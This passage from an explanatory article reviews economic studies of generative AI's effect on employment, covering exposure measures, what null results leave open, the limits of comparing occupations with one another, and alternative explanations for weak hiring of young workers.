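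Suppose half of all advertisements are for bookkeepers, with 60% exposure, and half are for carers, with 10%. The average is 35%. If bookkeepers' share of advertisements falls to 40%, the average drops by 5 points. If employers also remove some tasks that AI can do from the bookkeepers' advertisements, so that their exposure falls to 50%, the average drops by another 5 points. The interaction between the two changes reduces the total drop by 1 point, to 9, because the second change applies to fewer bookkeeping advertisements.

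From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, shifts in which occupations were advertised explained 52% of the decline in average AI exposure, and changes in the tasks within occupations explained 39.5%. An exposure score that stays fixed for each occupation doesn't capture those changes in tasks. But advertisements are an imperfect record of what people do at work, and this study doesn't establish that AI caused either change. Average exposure was also not steady before ChatGPT, since it had been rising until early 2022.

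### What a finding of no effect leaves open

A study may find no effect of AI on employment because there is none or because the study could not detect it. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) worked out how large an effect could exist without showing up in the data. From late 2024 to mid-2026, Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI. These workers reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or roughly a third of an hour for each hour of use.

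Meng and Chen assume that the more of an occupation's work people do with AI, the more employment there falls:

change in log employment = −q × (share of work time spent using AI).

q would be about 0.36 if employers turned all the time saved into job cuts, and 0 if they used it all to get more work done. In an occupation where people use AI for a tenth of their time, a q of 0.36 would mean that employment falls by 3.6%.

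Meng and Chen then repeated one of the Yale Budget Lab's comparisons with the household survey data. The result was compatible with any value of q up to 0.39. A second comparison was compatible with values up to 0.45. So neither result rules out the possibility that employers cut jobs for every hour that AI saved.

This doesn't make large job losses likely. If AI use takes up 5% of working time, even a q of 0.39 would lower employment by only about 2%. The studies found no clear effect partly because people used AI so little. A q of 0.39 is only just above the pessimistic case, so slightly better data might rule it out.

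Meng and Chen's calculation assumes that AI hours in each occupation rise in proportion to an exposure score, because they have no direct measure of those hours. They acknowledge that they chose some of their methods after they knew the results. The time-use figures come from reports by people who use AI at work, so the figures would leave out the hours an agent spent working unsupervised, for example on a firm's invoices overnight.

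### Effects common to every occupation

Most of these studies compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, or firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. This is a reasonable way to study a machine that affects one job, but it works less well for a general-purpose model because the comparison leaves out any effect the model has on all occupations alike.

A simplified version of the usual calculation shows why:

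change in employment in an occupation = δ + β × (its exposure) + other differences.

The researchers report β, which measures how much worse exposed occupations did than the rest. Everything that affected all occupations equally is in δ, including interest rates, population growth and any effect AI had on everyone. Dominski and colleagues say their method removes these common changes. This is normally an advantage because it also removes the effects of recessions.

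Suppose an economy consists of 1,000 bookkeepers, who are highly exposed to AI, and 1,000 nursing aides, who are barely exposed. Each row of the table below shows a different way AI could affect employment.

| What AI does | Change in bookkeepers | Change in nursing aides | Change in total jobs | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over some bookkeeping | −40 | 0 | −40 | Bookkeepers did 4 points worse |
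| Reduces demand for both | −100 | −60 | −160 | Bookkeepers did 4 points worse |
| Moves workers from one job to the other | −20 | +20 | 0 | Bookkeepers did 4 points worse |
| Takes over a little bookkeeping and makes patients richer | −10 | +30 | +20 | Bookkeepers did 4 points worse |

The comparison produces the same result whether the two occupations together lose 160 jobs or gain 20. An economist who assumed AI had no effect on nursing aides would report a loss of 40 jobs in every case.

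AI can affect nursing aides without doing any of their physical work. It may take over their record-keeping, or displaced bookkeepers may apply for their jobs. Bookkeepers who lose income also have less to spend, as factory workers did where robots spread. Researchers studying robots and telephone switching, though, could at least compare places that had the technology with places that had little or none.

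No occupation can serve as a comparison group unaffected by language models. In Dominski and colleagues' scores, average exposure rose from about 12 to 45 points between the years before generative AI and the arrival of agents. It rose by 65 points for programmers and by 9 even for dishwashers. Comparing firms has the same problem, because a firm that doesn't use AI may still lose customers to one that does.

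National employment totals include the common effect along with every other influence on employment. They make a very large common loss unlikely, because something equally large would have had to offset it. A small one is harder to rule out. Furman estimated that the boom in data centres and share prices had lowered American unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, so it could have hidden a common loss of about the same size from the use of AI at work, which comparisons between occupations would not have revealed.

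### Other reasons for weak junior hiring

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic started to cut back later that year. So young workers in exposed occupations might have fallen behind even if AI had had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by controlling for other characteristics of each occupation. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged growth in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026.

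| What the estimate allows for | Difference in growth, percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| How much of the work people can do from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates seem to explain little of the gap. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate the harm higher rates did to office employers. Meng and Chen cite a Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker that attributes up to a quarter of a similar decline to monetary policy.

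Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the rise and fall in young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment in these occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The remaining 17 points came afterwards, which is hard to explain as a return to normal. The gap is about the same size when computing jobs are excluded, so the troubles of technology companies can't account for it.

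Controlling for education changes the estimate most, cutting it in half, but this control is also the hardest to interpret. Students whose schooling suffered during the pandemic may have been less attractive to employers who recruit graduates, in which case the smaller estimate is better. But language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, so jobs may be exposed to AI because they require a degree. Controlling for education would then remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

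Remote work is another plausible explanation for the decline. Managers may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person, and the jobs people can do from home are often ones AI can help with. The evidence is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that remote work made little difference, but they cite a study of online professional profiles in which it explained much of the decline. Dominski and colleagues found that accounting for how common remote work is in each occupation reduced their estimate by up to half. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among recent graduates in 2026 was related to remote work.

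Any slowdown in hiring affects young workers most. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, so employers have to recruit others to keep the group the same size. If they recruit a fifth fewer, the group shrinks by about 5% in the first year. The number of employed 40-year-olds hardly changes, because most people who reach that age already have a job. Occupations exposed to AI depend particularly on recruits aged 22 or older, because more of these occupations require a degree.

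This explanation fits the state of the American labour market, which Rodgers and Kassens call "low-hire, low-fire". Higher Ed Dive reports that they nevertheless attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. Meng and Chen note that young workers in exposed occupations fell behind in a similar way during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before language models, which suggests that the business cycle plays a role. However, the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the age at which people start work differs less between occupations.

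None of these explanations seems able to account for the whole decline, but several together might. Summarizing the latest results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause. A reasonable reading is that AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed jobs, especially in customer service and office work, though possibly by well under 19%.

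### Whether the pattern fits wide reach and partial coverage

AI that can do part of the work in many jobs should cause few job losses overall, which matches the stable employment totals. It should do more harm where it can do most of a job, as is likely in junior jobs. Dominski and colleagues point out that less experienced workers tend to do a narrower set of tasks. If AI can answer routine questions and draft letters, it may cover most of what a new recruit in customer service does, but only a third of the work of a supervisor who also handles complaints, trains staff and negotiates refunds. Both can be recorded under the same occupation in the statistics, and therefore have the same exposure score.

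Employment among young workers fell in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, but did not show the same decline where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice, which is roughly what the model of mean and concentrated exposure would predict for workers who can shift to other tasks.

But the same data fit other explanations. Employment would also be stable if AI could already do most of the work in many jobs but firms had not yet adopted it. Employment could then change quickly once they did, whereas if AI can do only part of each job, workers would remain protected until the models improved. Employers might also be hiring less because of what they expect AI to do in a few years. That would reduce junior employment even at firms where AI has not yet replaced any work, and might help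 explain why the Danish decline was no larger at workplaces that promoted chatbots.

Employment records also don't show which kind of AI an employer used. A call centre may have replaced new recruits with a specialised chatbot that only answers questions about one company's products, or with a general-purpose agent that also issues refunds and updates accounts. Payroll data would look the same in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers would need to know which systems each firm runs and how many hours of work those systems do in each occupation, including hours without human supervision.
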